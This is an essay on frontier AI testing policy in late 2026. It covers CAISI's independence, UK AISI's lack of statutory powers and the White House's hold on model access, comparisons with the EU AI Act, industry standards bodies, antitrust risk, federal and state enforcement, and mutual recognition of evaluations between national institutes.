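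Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if a finding had changed for political reasons.

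A developer that shares unreleased models with one part of the government while in open conflict with another might reasonably fear that a bad test result would reach officials looking for leverage. Anthropic was in that position in March, when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. The Trade Secrets Act may not stop one agency from passing a secret to another, and the fewer people there are between the testers and the White House, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to pass it on.

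An administration can also use early knowledge of a model to decide who gets it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer gives officials a model three weeks before release, they may use that time to choose the developer's customers.

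Congress could make CAISI more independent by giving it its own budget, requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, and making it a crime to share a developer's secrets for any purpose other than safety. Officials would then find it harder to suppress or misuse a result, even if the president could still replace the director. The most obvious measure, barring the president from dismissing the director without good cause, would probably be struck down. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of a financial regulator.

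UK AISI is part of a government department, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade. Neither is fully insulated from politics, though there have been no comparable reports of their leaders asking testers to bypass their own department.

### Britain's missing power

UK AISI has more money than CAISI but no more authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five limit what the government can find out. It has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. Another four limit what it can do about a danger. It can't halt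 a deployment, and controls on internal use, safeguards for irreversible releases and redress for victims are all inadequate. The tenth gap is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

The committee stresses that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In 2024, for example, another committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November, as Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI*.

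Access broke down again in September 2026, this time because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

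The administration reversed its request in October, and access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The paper concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. If British testers had a similar window, a 17-day hold during it could leave them with less than a week.

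### The business secretary's reply

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He told the BBC that by legislating Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials have a narrower fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if there is a new regulator. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

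Reynolds is right that Britain can't control how fast American and Chinese companies build models, and the committee says that most leading developers are beyond the country's jurisdiction. But a testing duty can apply to sales without controlling development, as rules for imported cars and medicines do. Britain also has a developer to regulate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

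A developer's response to a testing law would depend on what it earned in Britain. Suppose it makes $2 billion a year there and the law costs it $50 million a year. Leaving would make no commercial sense, but launching late might, because three weeks without British sales would cost at most about $115 million, and much less if customers kept paying for the old model. A developer that thought the law might expose its weights could easily decide to lose those sales rather than take that risk.

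Britain is therefore more likely to get frontier models weeks late than to lose them. Even that delay could do harm if a new model is very good at finding software flaws, because attackers elsewhere may have it while British companies wait to use it on their own systems. A law could reduce this risk by giving selected defenders access to the model during the test.

The fear that a law would cost Britain its early access is weaker, because the September episode showed that Britain can lose that access without passing one. A statutory duty would give a developer a reason to resist such a request from Washington. But if the White House told the company to withhold a model and British law required a test before sale, it could obey both only by keeping the model off the British market until the Americans had finished.

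Reynolds's government may be less opposed to compulsion than he sounded. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in mid-October the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause is consistent with his statement if ministers want a reserve power for exceptional cases rather than routine testing of every model. But a foreign company that disliked legal compulsion would have reason to object to either. The committee is examining the bill as part of its longer inquiry.

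### How the EU compares

The EU's experience is the best available test of Reynolds's warning. Its AI Act has bound the same companies since August 2025, and most of the leading ones signed the code of practice and continued to sell in Europe. The EU also requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside the bloc, so that regulators have someone within their jurisdiction who must respond to them. Britain could copy this requirement.

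Companies have held products back from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model there because European regulation was too unpredictable, and Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025. Those disputes were about privacy and competition law, and the AI Act's duties for these models had not yet taken effect. These cases suggest that companies will delay or withhold particular products, but not that they will abandon a large market.

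Two differences make the European example less reassuring for Britain. The EU has more than six times as many people, so a developer loses far more by staying out of its market. The AI Act also leaves routine testing to the developer, and officials have to open a case before they can demand access. A British law that required every developer to submit its model to UK AISI before launch would impose a heavier requirement than the AI Act does.

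The EU's record suggests that Britain could safely adopt a modest version on its own, in which developers would have to test and report, and UK AISI could demand access when it had a reason. A compulsory test of every model would be riskier, and Britain would be more likely to succeed if it acted together with the EU or Japan.

No such law can reach everyone who uses a model whose weights are free to download. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which makes the models hard to control after release. Britain could still regulate companies that host these models or build products on them, but it could not regulate someone running one on a private computer.

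### Private testers and an industry body

Governments short of staff could leave most of the testing to others. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private bodies, the IVOs, which can pay specialists better than a ministry can and whose income grows with the number of models. The government would still need enough expertise to tell a good IVO from a bad one, but that takes fewer people than testing every model.

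In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American-led AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body of this kind, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

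FINRA works because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. A broker that FINRA expels usually has to close. Without a similar law, an AI developer that failed a test could leave the standards body and launch anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her examples included measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find.

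The brokers' record of regulating themselves is mixed. Bernard Madoff served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners inspected his brokerage without discovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, so the case does not simply favor public regulators.

| | Government tester | Licensed private bodies | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Voluntary in the US and UK; the EU can compel a test case by case | Pending, in the FRONTIER Act | Under discussion |
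| Who pays | Taxpayers | Probably the developer being assessed | Members, if it follows FINRA |
| Who sees a developer's secrets | Officials, and possibly other agencies | The chosen IVO, with its reports going to the Commerce Department | The body's staff, who may come from rivals |
| Main weakness | Political direction and small budgets | Dependence on clients | Control by the largest developers |

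An industry body poses the greatest risk to trade secrets, because competitors would run it. Its members could vote on general rules while independent staff handled the models, but a small developer might still doubt that its test results would be kept from the three companies that founded the body. A government tester could face political pressure, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

### Antitrust limits

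Competitors that agree to test each other's products, or to slow down, may also break the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

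American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Similar public statements by several executives are not in themselves an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies coordinated. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would help them. The companies would face much greater legal risk if they agreed to postpone their next models by two months, because customers would lose two months of competition and no official would have approved the delay.

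Joint testing by developers could expose the testing body to antitrust claims. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body liable after an executive used a position on one of its committees to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was unsafe. The executive's company dominated the market for such devices, and the rival lost sales. A small developer could bring a similar case if a body led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed the developer's model on doubtful grounds.

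The companies can reduce that risk by publishing the tests' criteria, letting independent staff apply them and giving every developer an appeal. They should also keep launch dates and prices out of their discussions. Government supervision would help more. Courts have sometimes exempted stock exchanges from antitrust law where the SEC had authority over the challenged conduct, so a standards body with a public supervisor would have a stronger antitrust defense than a purely private one.

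Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems right for sharing test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour. But a body with the power to keep models off the market would need an explicit statute, if only to prevent a developer it blocked from overturning the decision with an antitrust suit.

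### Federal or state enforcement

The United States also has to decide whether the federal government or the states should enforce the rules. The states' laws are in force or forthcoming, and the FRONTIER Act would displace much of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can displace them.

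Trade secrecy gives developers a good argument for a single federal regime. If ten states each demanded summaries of internal risks, ten offices, each with its own security and public records law, would hold similar confidential documents. Most states also couldn't hire enough people to judge a biological test, and only the federal government can run a classified one.

Supporters of state laws can answer that the federal alternative barely exists. If Congress overrode California's law and moved its functions to CAISI, it would replace a working reporting requirement with a small office that has no permanent director and no longer publishes its findings. A state attorney general, whom the president cannot dismiss, can also act when federal officials choose not to. Published documents involve less duplication than it seems, because one safety framework on a company's website can satisfy several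 states.

The timing of a shift from state to federal enforcement matters more than the principle. Congress could keep state laws in force until a federal regulator has rules, secure systems and a minimum number of qualified staff. After that, developers would file confidential material once, with the federal regulator, and state attorneys general could still sue over false or missing reports. The FRONTIER Act's plan to forward confidential reports to participating states would lose part of the benefit of filing with a single regulator. States could instead read the reports in a secure federal system, without keeping copies.

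### Could one country's test serve the others?

The same duplication exists between countries. Ten countries besides Britain have set up institutes like UK AISI. If all eleven tested every model and each had a 2% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%. If one institute did the testing and the others accepted its results, the chance would stay at 2%.

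Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratory used agreed methods and passed inspections. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Under a similar agreement on AI, one institute could measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and each country could decide whether the score was too high.

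The institutes share some of the tools they would need to rely on each other's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several of them, and evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but it doesn't guarantee that two institutes ask equally hard questions or are equally good at drawing out a model's full ability. They would first have to test the same older model separately and compare scores. Each test report would also need to identify the version tested, so that a foreign regulator could check it against the one on sale.

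Some tests would have to stay national. CAISI can't send classified questions abroad, and Singapore's evaluators wanted to know about content that is harmful specifically in Singapore. A country might also want its own experts to repeat a test whose result was close to the danger threshold. They could work at the first institute's premises or in a secure enclave, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over another copy.

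Choosing which institute tests first would be harder. The case for CAISI is that most frontier models are American and the White House has already insisted on reviewing them before Britain does. But other governments would then have to trust an office that no longer publishes its results and whose staff report informally to the president's aides. UK AISI has a better-funded team and belongs to neither of the leading AI powers, but it can lose access to models whenever the US government objects.

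A joint test would be easier for both sides to accept. CAISI and UK AISI already test some of the same models, so they could agree on one set of unclassified tests, run it together and send the results to other governments. Only Americans would run the classified part. Britain could propose this in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification.
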